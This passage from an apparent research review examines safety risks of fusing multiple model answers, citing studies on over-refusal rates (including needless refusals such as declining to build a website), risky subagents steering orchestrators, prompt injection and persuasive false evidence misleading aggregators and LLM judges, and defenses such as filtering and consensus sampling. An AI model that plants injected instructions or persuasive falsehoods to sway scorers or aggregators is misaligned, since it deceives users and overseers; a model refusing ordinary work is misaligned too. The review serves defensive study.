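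Omitting the harmful text is usually the best outcome, and there is some indirect evidence that combining answers can do this. *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety, and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (2024) had a model answer as several experts and then combine the answers. Using two or more experts significantly reduced toxicity. The paper attributes this to the many safe answers from a safety-trained model, which can crowd out toxic details. This is encouraging for a pool with one harmful candidate, but the experiment did not deliberately include one.

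*Mixture-of-Models* (2026) gives a less favorable result for a system in which models propose answers and score one another's proposals. On a test of harmful generation where lower scores are better, three single models scored 0.118, 0.155 and 0.018, and three mixtures scored 0.150, 0.091 and 0.156. All the mixtures did worse than the safest single model, and two did about as badly as the least safe single model. Adding other models to a very safe one may therefore make the system less safe.

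Finally, the model may restate the harmful content in fluent new wording. The user then sees one confident text, with no sign that only one candidate contained the passage. Rewriting may also make the passage harder to detect. *ARB* (2026) cites a test of programs that identify text written by ChatGPT. Their accuracy fell by about 12 to 13 points when the text was translated, summarized or paraphrased with its content held fixed. The analogy is limited because those programs rely heavily on style, which rewriting changes. A filter that looks for dangerous content might lose much less accuracy.

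### When some candidates refuse

Models often disagree about which requests to refuse. In *FalseReject* (2025), a study of needless refusal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of the prompts that Claude refused. A panel of these two models would therefore often produce one refusal and one answer. Models also disagree about clearly hazardous requests. *BioTIER* (2026) put 398 hazardous biology questions to 52 models, and only 10 of the questions (2.5%) drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. A panel of three or four models would agree more often, because it is less likely to include a permissive one.

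Because a refusal contains little to merge, a synthesizer told to combine the best parts of all candidates gets nearly all its usable material from whichever candidate complied, even if the other four refused. The output could also become what *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) calls a partial refusal, such as "I do not endorse but I suppose you could do the following..." The refusals would add a disclaimer to the harmful content, which would make the output sound more responsible without making it less dangerous.

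A scorer that rewards agreement, such as ModeX, might instead favor refusals. Refusals tend to use similar stock phrases, so they may form the largest group even when the complying answers also agree in substance. Both tendencies are inferences from how the methods work.

A system can instead apply an explicit rule to the refusals. The cost of a strict rule is needless refusal, as this example shows. Assume five independent candidates, each of which refuses a harmful request 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time:

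| Rule | Harmful request answered | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 20% | 10% |
| Refuse if any of the five refuses | 0.03% | 41% |
| Follow the majority | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Answer if any of the five answers | 67% | 0.001% |

Refusing whenever any candidate refuses almost eliminates harmful answers, but it also refuses two in five harmless requests. A synthesizer that builds its answer from the candidates that complied behaves like the last row. Following the majority improves on a single answer in both columns, but the improvement is smaller if the candidates tend to make the same mistakes. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses the models' probabilities instead of counting votes. Its method favors text that several models would produce and gives no answer when it finds no such text.

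The example also treats every refusal as equally informative, but real models differ greatly. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found rates of needless refusal from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to create a website because it would feature "debatable content." A model's rate of needless refusal had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Airavata, which had the highest rate of needless refusal, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. If a panel refuses whenever any member does, adding a model like Airavata would block many harmless requests, and its refusals would be weak evidence that a request is harmful.

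### A safer answer in the pool may not decide the outcome

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when one of several responses is unsafe. It studies agents that choose actions. An orchestrator, a model that cannot change files itself, gives work to four subagents and decides whose advice to follow. In every task, one subagent has a risky goal by design, while the other three serve the user. For example, the task might be to free disk space with a cleaning tool whose script deletes too much.

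The following results come from eight orchestrators running in the same software. The first two rows cover tasks where at least one subagent returned an unsafe response. The last two cover tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one response recommended a dangerous action.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe adoption | Tasks in which the orchestrator accepts an unsafe recommendation | 63.8% when it could choose whom to consult, 33.5% when it had to consult all four |
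| Propagation | Tasks in which the risk reaches the final state of the files or system | 28.6% when it could choose, about five points lower with all four |
| Safer response present | Tasks in which another subagent returned a safer response | 84.0% |
| Safer response decisive | Tasks in which that safer response determined the outcome | 25.0% |

Consulting every subagent nearly halved unsafe adoption but barely reduced propagation, which rose slightly for two of the eight orchestrators. One reason is that some of the extra responses supported the risky one. The share of tasks with evidence supporting it rose from 39.0% to 64.5%, while the share with evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2%. Subagents could also do damage when the orchestrator did not accept their advice. A dangerous action took place in 12.2% of the tasks without unsafe adoption, compared with 42.6% of those with it.

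The second reason does not apply to combining text, because a candidate answer cannot delete a file while the synthesizer is reading it. The risk propagated in 13.4% of tasks when evidence against a response led the orchestrator to change course before the first action, and in 56.5% when the change came later. A synthesizer reads all its candidates before the user sees anything, so its situation is closer to the 13.4% case. The gap between the last two rows of the table is a stronger reason for concern, because it shows that a safer response in the pool does not always prevail.

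An unsafe adoption rate of 33.5% would also be too high for a synthesizer facing the risks in the opening calculation, because the break-even value of c is about 25% with four independent candidates instead of five. The comparison is rough, because the study planted a risky subagent in every task. The starting figure of 63.8% also warrants some caution, since Mao and colleagues report exactly the same rate for a different group, the tasks without an independent check.

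The model names shown with the responses also influenced the orchestrator. Even after evidence had contradicted a risky response, swapping the displayed names raised its adoption from 58.0% to 69.9%. A synthesizer that sees which company's model wrote each candidate might have a similar bias. In a test with one orchestrator in three software environments, hiding the names improved 20 of 24 measurements, but harm in the final state fell in only one environment and rose slightly in the other two. Hiding names is therefore at best a partial remedy.

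### Harm that no candidate contained

The opening calculation counts only unsafe material that is already in the pool. A generative synthesizer can also add unsafe material from its own training, just as it can add a false statement. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that input text on a dangerous subject can make this more likely, even when the text argues against the harm. Their inputs were web pages, not candidate answers.

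They tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests, with and without a web page. GPT-4o rated every response from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance:

| What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request and a page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
| The request and a relevant page that argues against the harm | 2.25 |
| The request and a relevant page that directly enables the harm | 2.91 |

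Pages that argued against the harm raised the score by 25%, and seven of the eight models showed the effect. Nawal and colleagues think relevant text activates knowledge the model already has. The harmful details in the responses were often absent from the page. The models also refused again when the researchers masked the words that identified the subject, even though the page still opposed the harm.

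A refusal that explains why a nerve agent is dangerous argues against the harm, but it is also text relevant to the request, so several such refusals in a fusor's prompt might make it more likely to comply than the request alone would. No one appears to have tested this, and the opposite is also plausible, because an explicit refusal gives the fusor an example to follow. Best-of-N does not have this problem because it selects an existing answer instead of writing a new one.

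The models in the table retrieved each page with a tool, whereas a synthesizer normally finds the candidates in its prompt. Placing the pages directly in the prompt gave a mean of 2.47 across all kinds of relevant page, compared with 2.66 for retrieval, so the effect of opposing pages alone may also be smaller in that setting. The effect was much smaller for several closed models, with an increase of 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused nearly all the requests to begin with, but it was 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. None of these closed models is a current flagship, and the open models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest synthesizers in use today.

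When Nawal and colleagues replaced the pages with summaries, the problem remained, and the mean score was still 0.58 points higher than with no page. A synthesizer that works from notes, as Wu and colleagues' Standard Council does, may therefore have the same weakness. A safety filter also needs the user's request as input. One filter detected 86.1% of the pairs of harmful request and page, but only 35.0% when a neutral instruction to summarize replaced the request.

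### Safety rules for the fusor

Khairi and colleagues note that fusion, unlike best-of-N, lets a developer put specific safety guidelines or a constitution (a written set of principles for the model to follow) in the prompt. Their main results measure answer quality, not how well a fusor follows such rules.

Such rules may make a fusor more cautious without making it better at recognizing harm. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that standing instructions change a model's general tendency to refuse or comply more than they improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the same holds for fusion, a fusor with a stricter prompt would remove more dangerous passages but also more harmless ones, such as the overdose warning in an answer about a medicine.

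Khairi and colleagues also suggest a hard filter that removes unsafe candidates before fusion. They acknowledge that neither fusion nor best-of-N can fully protect a model trained on combined answers from a hostile source model. They think fusion probably protects it less, because a fusor may be more open to prompt injection, in which text in a candidate acts as an instruction. They tested pools with weaker models but none with truly adversarial candidates.

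## Can one misleading candidate take over the final answer?

In the tablet example, the correct limit is 4 a day, and candidate C's "Up to 8 a day" is easy to outvote. Suppose C instead contains the claims that a recent trial found 8 tablets safe and that the limit of 4 comes from outdated labels. If no such trial exists, C now contains two falsehoods, but a synthesizer may give it more weight than A and B, which include no reasons. This is persuasion, a convincing argument for something false. It can happen unintentionally, because a model can produce a fluent defense of its own mistake.

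The other route is prompt injection, which Khairi and colleagues raised as a risk for fusion. A candidate contains text that the synthesizer follows as an instruction, such as to disregard the other answers. The text may come from a hostile model, or an honest model may have copied it from a web page.

### Why a generative synthesizer is open to both

A generative synthesizer receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the candidates as one stretch of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is a weakness. Databases once had a similar problem, which developers solved by making the software handle commands and data separately. A language model does not separate them, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking the candidates as data,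 or training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, lowers the risk. But David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do.

Persuasion would remain a problem even if models could separate instructions from data perfectly. A fusor has to weigh the candidates' reasons, and false reasons can look like good ones. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5 rated the subtlest claims 1.94 on average without support and 3.91 with carefully fabricated evidence. Across all the models, such evidence raised belief in false claims by an average of 93%. A warning from a second model that looked for signs of deceptive intent consistently reduced the effect.

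Those models rated one claim at a time, whereas a synthesizer also sees competing answers. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested small open models as judges between a neutral correct answer and a forceful false one. The judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence, even though the correct one was also in the prompt. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges may do better.

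### How a candidate can fool a scorer

An extractive synthesizer has the same weakness if its scorer is a language model. David C gives the example of a job application with hidden text that tells a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The system writes no new text about the applicant, but it still makes the wrong choice. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and found significant vulnerabilities in systems that use models as judges.

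Persuasion also works on models that score answers. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive remarks to wrong solutions to mathematics problems without changing the mathematics. All 14 judge models they tested were susceptible. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for wrong solutions on one set of problems rose by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. GPT-4o was the most robust, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much safer, and telling the judges to guard against such influence helped only partly. Even a rise of a few percent can decide which of two close candidates best-of-N returns.

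The scorer's design probably affects how far the damage can spread, though this is an inference. If the scorer reads one candidate at a time, an injected instruction can inflate only that candidate's score. If it reads all the candidates together, the instruction might also lower the other scores. A scorer that only counts shared words, like the one in ModeX, cannot follow an instruction or respond to an argument, but it could still choose a false answer if several candidates give nearly the same one.

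A system can also combine several scorers, for instance by taking the median of their scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives the theoretical limit for such panels, which can tolerate corruption only in fewer than half of their scorers. A panel of several models might still exceed this limit, because one persuasive candidate could mislead most of them at once.

### One misleading model among seven

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured how one misleading model affects a Mixture-of-Agents with seven models: three in the first layer, three in the second and an aggregator.

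One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, with four options each. The aggregator could not see the passage, so it had to rely on the three responses from the second layer. The honest models knew the correct answer and argued for it without stating it outright. In the most damaging setup, each of the six models before the aggregator saw only an excerpt of the passage, and one model in the second layer argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. With Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator, the results were:

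| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aggregator alone, without the passage | 37.9% |
| Seven honest models | 92.8% |
| Six honest models and one misleading model | 44.3% |

One misleading response therefore eliminated nearly all the benefit of the honest ones. The loss of one excerpt explains little of this, because when Wolf and colleagues removed the misleading response along with its excerpt, accuracy was about 89%, 45.1 points higher than with the response included.

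The damage was smaller when all six models saw the whole passage and the misleading model also read the first layer's responses. The aggregator, here a Llama 3.1 model, still could not see the passage:

| Aggregator size | All models honest | One model argues for a wrong answer | One model also argues against the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
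| 405 billion | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

Arguing against the right answer did much more harm than supporting a wrong one, and larger aggregators were harder to mislead. Honest responses earlier in the chain also reduced the harm. With the 70-billion-parameter aggregator, three models that argued against the right answer cut accuracy to 23.2% when they filled the first layer, but only to 64.2% when they filled the second, where they read honest responses before writing their own.

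AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests, is better evidence about fusion itself because the aggregator saw the same request as the other models and could use its own knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B had a win rate of 38.1% on its own and 49.2% as the aggregator for honest models. When one second-layer model was misleading, the rate fell to 37.9%, slightly below Llama alone. Larger aggregators lost about as much as smaller ones on this test, so choosing a stronger aggregator is not a reliable defense.

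Wolf and colleagues tested only generative aggregators, so we can only infer what their results mean for extractive synthesis. If the three second-layer models in the Mixtral test had stated their answers, choosing one at random would have returned the misleading answer a third of the time, whereas the fused answer was wrong 55.7% of the time. A majority vote would always have been right, but only because the two honest models already knew the correct answer. On open-ended requests, best-of-N would keep a misleading candidate from distorting the text of the others, but if the scorer chose that candidate, the user would receive all of it.

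### Removing the response that differs

Wolf and colleagues tested four defenses, none of which needs to know which model is misleading. The simplest effective one, Cluster & Filter, works in three steps:

1. Convert each second-layer response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Divide the responses into two groups according to their distance from one another.
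3. Discard the smaller group and give the rest to the aggregator.

Dropout & Cluster applies the same idea to the aggregator's output. The aggregator first writes an answer from every non-empty subset of the responses, so three responses produce seven answers. The system then groups these answers, discards the smaller group and has the aggregator write a final answer from the rest. Dropout & Vote uses the same subsets but takes the most common answer. Cluster & Prompt keeps all the responses and tells the aggregator which ones belong together.

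| Defense in the Mixtral test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% |

Cluster & Filter did slightly better than Dropout & Cluster and needs far fewer model calls. Voting can fail because four of the seven subsets contain the misleading response, and if the aggregator adopts its answer in all four, that answer wins the vote. On AlpacaEval, both clustering defenses brought the win rate back to about 50%, as high as with honest models only.

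These tests favor the defenses. Every honest model in the reading test argued for the same correct answer, so the response that differed was the false one by design. With only three responses, splitting them into two groups also leaves one alone unless the grouping fails, so Cluster & Filter would discard a response even if all three were honest.

### What such a filter can throw away

Like any filter based on agreement, Cluster & Filter would probably discard a true warning about a drug interaction as readily as an invented one if only one candidate included it. Wu and colleagues found that generative synthesizers already lose many of the points made by only one candidate, and Cluster & Filter would remove even more of them.

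In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) collected 16 responses from each of three open models to 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. The correct answer was therefore among the responses in 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong. A filter that kept only the most common answer would discard the correct one on about 9 of every 100 questions.

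Giving minority answers more influence has its own cost, because it can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang count the two effects separately:

ΔA = (R − D) / N

where ΔA is the change in accuracy, R is the number of wrong answers corrected, D is the number of correct answers spoiled, and N is the number of cases. One method had the model write eight programs to solve each question, then replaced the majority answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.59 answers per 100 and spoiled none. When five programs were enough, it corrected 2.81 and spoiled 0.67. Asking a less accurate model for a second opinion spoiled more answers than it corrected at both thresholds, though the net change could be chance.

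Training can also make a synthesizer better at recognizing a correct minority answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small Qwen model to write a solution from eight candidates. On AIME25, a mathematics competition, it scored 50.0%, compared with 45.9% for majority voting and 44.9% for the same model without this training. It gained most when no answer had much support. Training without easy cases, in which the majority was right, gave only 46.1%. None of the candidates was deliberately misleading, so the results do not show whether the trained model could distinguish a correct minority answer from a persuasive false one.

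Systems in which models discuss their answers over several rounds also depend on dissent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, derive a condition for when a group can recover from a wrong majority. Let c be how often a model that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer instead of its own. The group can recover only if c is below

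c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here, a is how often a model that goes along with the majority also privately adopts the majority's answer. The net correction rate, γ, is how much more often models that see dissent move toward the right answer than away from it. With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is about 0.55, so a correct minority can prevail only if models hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. When Mansuri and colleagues forced models to withhold all dissent, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. A filter that removes minority answers between rounds would probably have a similar effect, but they did not test one.

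Finally, the false answers may agree with one another more than the honest ones do. *SMSR* (2026) tested agents with false information in their stored memory. The system answered each question five times and returned the most common wording. In one run, it selected the false answer in 12 of 15 scenarios because the false answers were worded identically while the honest ones varied. Comparing verdicts instead of exact wording worked much better, but the false answer still won 37.8% of the time over 450 trials. Clustering by meaning should also reduce this problem, but a consistent false claim can still look like the strongest group.

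Another option is to weight each model's vote by its past accuracy. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) simulates a panel in which one or more models give wrong answers on purpose. If a model is wrong nearly every time, the system can learn to treat its vote as evidence for the opposite answer. This fails when different models mislead at different times, because each is wrong only some of the time and none builds up a clearly bad record. The method also needs a history of answers, which a new system doesn't have.

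### When the synthesizer has only one report

Wang and Mannby (2026) report a more extreme result in a workshop paper, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They asked two-option questions about short fictional passages, so that no model could know the answer from its training. A worker model read the passage and reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which could see neither the passage nor the attempts to mislead the worker. The five aggregators tested were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

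| What the aggregator received | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| A report from an honest worker | 0 of 780 |
| A report from a worker under attack | 94.7% to 98.0%, depending on the aggregator |
| The same kind of report and the original passage | 0 of 780 |

The aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases where the attack had misled the worker. The test differs from Wolf and colleagues', although the result looks much worse. Each aggregator had a single report, no competing candidate and no other way to learn about a fictional event, so accepting the report was the reasonable choice. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a synthesizer lacks evidence, but reveals little about how well models combine conflicting answers.

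An extractive synthesizer would presumably do no better here, because best-of-N would return the only report in the pool and a splicer could only rearrange it. A scorer given the original passage could detect the error but would still have no correct candidate to choose. The system would then have to return no answer or copy one from the passage. A generative synthesizer given the passage can write the correct answer, as all five aggregators did.

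Wang and Mannby's tests with real software show that evidence can be lost before it reaches the synthesizer. They placed false records among genuine files and asked Claude Code, a coding tool, to answer questions from them. When Claude Opus 5 read the files directly, in all 180 runs it noticed that the false record lacked proof of origin, and it accepted the false claim only once. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read the files and reported back to Opus 5, the final answer was wrong in 75 of 180 runs. Haiku mentioned the missing proof of origin in only 96 runs. The final answer was wrong in 22% of those runs and 64% of the others.

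This comparison suggests a risk for synthesizers that work from notes or pass answers through several layers, because each rewrite can remove a detail that would have exposed a falsehood. But it does not prove that the omission caused the errors, and a different false record showed no such pattern. Copying a passage verbatim would keep any revealing detail in it, though an extractive synthesizer could still leave out the whole passage. This is also an inference, since none of these tests used extractive synthesis.

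Wang and Mannby found that an explicit instruction aimed at the model failed in every setup where they tried it, while false records that looked ordinary often succeeded. Current models may therefore resist simple prompt injection better than plausible false evidence, although one set of tests can't rule out more effective injections.

Models also accepted the same false text more often when it arrived as the result of a tool call (85% of cases) than when it arrived as a message from another model (46%). Presenting candidates to a fusor as unverified claims might therefore give some protection. In a small test with real software, telling the main model that the files might be unreliable cut wrong answers from 15 of 40 to 1 of 40. Requiring the weaker model to quote the original record cut them to 3 of 40, but the difference between the two defenses could easily be chance.

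## Can a system combine both methods and keep the protections of each?

A system can combine extraction and generation, but it keeps only some of the protections of each. Copying protects a passage only until a model rewrites it, and a model that writes freely can add a claim at any point. Practical designs therefore limit what the writing model reads, keep some of its wording fixed, or check what it wrote. Two other designs have mathematical guarantees that hold only under strict conditions.

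### Filtering candidates before fusion

A system can first use a filter that checks each candidate together with the request and discards any it classifies as unsafe. The fusor then generates an answer from the rest. LLM-Blender also selects candidates before generating an answer, but it removes weak candidates instead of unsafe ones.

Take the earlier case of five independent candidates, each unsafe with probability 1%. If the filter catches 90% of unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is

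1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)⁵ = 0.005

or 0.5%. Even a fusor that repeated everything it read would then pass on unsafe text half as often as a single unfiltered answer would contain it. The filter also keeps one harmful candidate from making the fusor refuse the whole task.

Filtering candidates can remove harmless content. If the filter wrongly discards 5% of harmless candidates, a pool of five harmless ones loses at least one of them 22.6% of the time, along with any point that only that candidate made. Filtering passages instead of whole candidates loses less, but it can separate an instruction from its warning.

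A filter might also catch 90% of unsafe text overall but miss nearly all of it in a rare language, in which case extra candidates in that language only add risk. Because the filter reads one candidate at a time, it can't catch two harmless passages that identify an anonymous witness only when joined, or anything the fusor adds. A second filter on the finished text could catch both problems if it recognizes the harm in the new wording.

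### Writing only from extracted claims

Standard Council uses another design, in which the writer receives only the request and a list of claims that a separate model call, the extractor, has taken from the candidates. Wu and colleagues note that the writer can still draw on its own knowledge.

In the tablet example, a useful entry would read "limit of 4 tablets a day; not with kidney disease; from candidate A". The condition has to stay in the same entry as the limit, or a later step could drop one and keep the other. The label "from candidate A" lets a reader trace the claim to the answer it came from.

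This design protects the writer from a candidate's rhetoric. Candidate C's reference to "outdated labels" might influence a fusor that reads the full answer, but it has less influence as one entry in a list. But the extractor still reads the original text, so an injected instruction could corrupt the list. As with scorers, reading each candidate in a separate call would limit the damage to that candidate's claims.

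The protection also depends on the writer using only what is on the list. Atomic Self-Consistency, for example, filters claims by agreement but then tells the writer to add missing details. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how closely a model follows such material. Its system builds an argument in steps, each with a planned subtopic and rhetorical structure, such as giving an example. A final synthesis call turns these steps into finished prose, using one of four modes that range from near-verbatim to free.

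In the Strict mode, a judge model checked 1,000 arguments about plastic pollution, each built from three steps:

| Check in Strict mode | Passed |
|---|---|
| The step has the planned structure | 99.7% |
| The final argument keeps that structure | 96.2% |
| The step covers the planned subtopic | 87.8% |
| The final argument covers that subtopic | 93.5% |
| The final argument keeps the order of the steps | 87.9% |

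Even Strict synthesis changed the order in about one in eight arguments. Coverage of subtopics rose, perhaps because a whole argument has more places to mention a subtopic than a single step does. Strict scored highest of the four modes, but Faithful unexpectedly scored below Restructured. A prompt that demands faithfulness may therefore produce no more of it than a looser prompt.

Bamberger and colleagues also report that strict synthesis can produce stilted prose, while looser synthesis reads better but follows the steps less closely. These checks covered topics and structure, so an argument could pass them all and still contain a wrong number. The steps also came from one model's reasoning, which should contain fewer contradictions than several candidate answers.

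### Copying critical passages and rewriting the rest

A system can use placeholders to protect passages that are too important to reword, such as doses, warnings and conditions. It first replaces each of these passages in the candidate answers with a code such as DOSE-1. The writing model then composes the answer around the codes, and ordinary software restores the original text. The software can reject any draft in which a code is missing or appears twice.

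If DOSE-1 stands for candidate A's whole sentence, the output must contain "Up to 4 tablets a day, but not with kidney disease." The writer cannot turn 4 and 8 into a range or drop the exception, because it never writes those words itself.

Exact copying preserves false passages as reliably as true ones, including candidate C's "Up to 8 a day." The writer could also put DOSE-1 under the name of a different medicine, the same splicing error as in the Europa and Saturn example, or weaken it by adding "This limit is very cautious." Including the medicine's name in the copied passage makes a misplaced dose easier to notice. Catching a comment that weakens the limit requires checking the surrounding text.

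The marking step is another weak point. A rule that marks sentences containing numbers or the word "warning" would miss "People with kidney disease should avoid it," and the writer could then omit that sentence. A rule that protects exact quantities would also protect those in a recipe for a poison, so the safety filter has to run before the marking step.

### Checking each sentence of the output

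Finally, after the system writes the output, a checker, usually another model, can compare each sentence with the candidate answers or with original sources such as the medicine's label. The system then deletes or rewrites the sentences that fail.

The errors the check can catch depend on what it compares the output with. A check against the candidates catches the invented range of 4 to 8 tablets but misses candidate C's limit of 8, which only the label shows to be wrong. It would also remove a true correction that no candidate made, while a check against the label would keep it. Original sources are therefore the better standard where they exist, as Wang and Mannby's aggregators showed when given the passage itself.

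Neither version detects an omission, such as a missing kidney warning. Detecting one requires a second check that looks in the output for each warning in the candidate answers.

Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If the checker has an independent 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each good sentence, an answer with 20 good sentences has a 45.6% chance of losing at least one. Deleting a sentence can also leave the next one beginning with an "It" that refers to nothing. A rewrite avoids that problem but creates new text that also needs to be checked.

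### Consensus sampling

All four designs depend on a model or a rule to recognize which text is harmful, unsupported or important. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir, presents a method that instead compares the probabilities that several models give to the same text. The method mainly targets harms that no reader could find by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary prose or a security flaw planted in long code.

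Suppose there are k models, and the developer assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which. For a given request, model i produces answer y with probability pᵢ(y). The system then works in rounds:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and samples an answer y from it.
2. Every model calculates the probability it gives to exactly that text.
3. The system returns y with probability a(y), the mean of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the mean of all k.
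4. If it does not return y, it starts a new round. After R unsuccessful rounds it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

A text that only one model finds likely has a low numerator, so the system rarely accepts it. Here is a small invented case with three models, s = 2 and three possible answers. The third model is the unsafe one:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of two lowest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
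|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 4 a day" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.383 | 71.7% |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.220 | 0.310 | 71.0% |
| "Up to 8 a day" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.307 | 3.3% |

Picking a model at random and returning its answer would have a 30.7% chance of giving the dangerous limit of 8. Under the acceptance rule, a round returns that limit with probability 0.307 × 0.033, or about 1%, which is the rate at which the two safe models each give it.

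Z, the chance that a round returns any answer, is the sum of the "two lowest" column, 0.505. Raising R from 1 to 4 lowers the chance that the system abstains from 49.5% to (1 − 0.505)⁴, or 6.0%, but raises the chance that it returns the dangerous answer from 1.0% to 1.9%.

The general guarantee concerns any set U of unsafe answers. If q(U) is the chance that the system returns one of them, then

q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

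where a model's risk is its own chance of producing an answer in U. In the example the limit is 4 × 0.01, or 4%, and the actual figure of 1.9% is well below it. Nobody has to list the unsafe answers for the guarantee to hold. The paper also proves that the trade-off is the best possible, in the sense that no other method can abstain less often without a weaker worst-case guarantee.

The guarantee is useful only if the assumption about s is correct. If two of the three models were like model 3, the average risk of the two safest would be (0.01 + 0.90)/2, or 45.5%. Four times that is 182%, so the guarantee would set no limit on the risk. Models from different companies may also fail together, because some jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) work on many of them.

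Useful answers require a second assumption, that the safe models overlap. Overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each. In the example it is 0.50 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.90. When the safe models are a majority, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − overlap/s)ᴿ

which is 9.2% here. With an overlap of 0.2, the same formula allows abstention on up to 65.6% of requests. For long answers the overlap can be tiny, because two good models rarely choose the same words. The paper expects more overlap for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and the identification of facts. It suggests increasing overlap by having large models supply short hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer.

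Like AdaFuse, the method also needs token probabilities from every model, which may rule out closed models.

In the main experiment, three sources generated images for 30 prompts, and one of them hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. Conditions were ideal because both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

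*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) includes a later variant of the algorithm that is meant to abstain less often. It stores the answers it rejects, and if all R rounds fail, it tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the stored answers. The original guarantee does not cover rejected answers, so any guarantee for them needs a separate proof.

### Why the guarantee does not cover later rewriting

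Consensus sampling is extractive because it returns a whole sampled answer or nothing. Its guarantee limits how often that answer is unsafe. If a fusor then rewrites the answer to improve its style and adds a dangerous claim to 5% of safe answers, the limit on total risk in the example rises from 4% to 9%. The theorem still applies if one measures the safe models' risk after the same rewriting, but that risk then includes the effect of the fusor's changes.

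Fusing the accepted answer with the rejected ones would be worse. The model that writes the fused answer would then receive text from the unsafe model that had not passed the acceptance rule, so the rule would no longer limit the unsafe model's influence.

Two arrangements might keep part of the guarantee, though both are inferences from the theorem, without test results. The system could use consensus sampling only for a short critical statement, such as the daily limit, and insert it verbatim in place of a placeholder. The guarantee would cover that statement but not the prose around it. Alternatively, several fusors could each write an answer from the same candidates, and consensus sampling could choose among those answers. The guarantee would then cover the finished text, but one persuasive candidate might mislead most of the fusors, leaving too few safe ones for the guarantee to hold.

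### RobustRAG

An earlier method does cover text that a model writes at the end. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, studied systems that answer questions from retrieved web pages, a few of which an attacker may control. Their method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each page separately, so a malicious page can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. These answers correspond to the candidate answers, and the system can combine them in two ways.

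The first is a strict form of writing from extracted claims that uses keywords. Software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages or the earlier answers.

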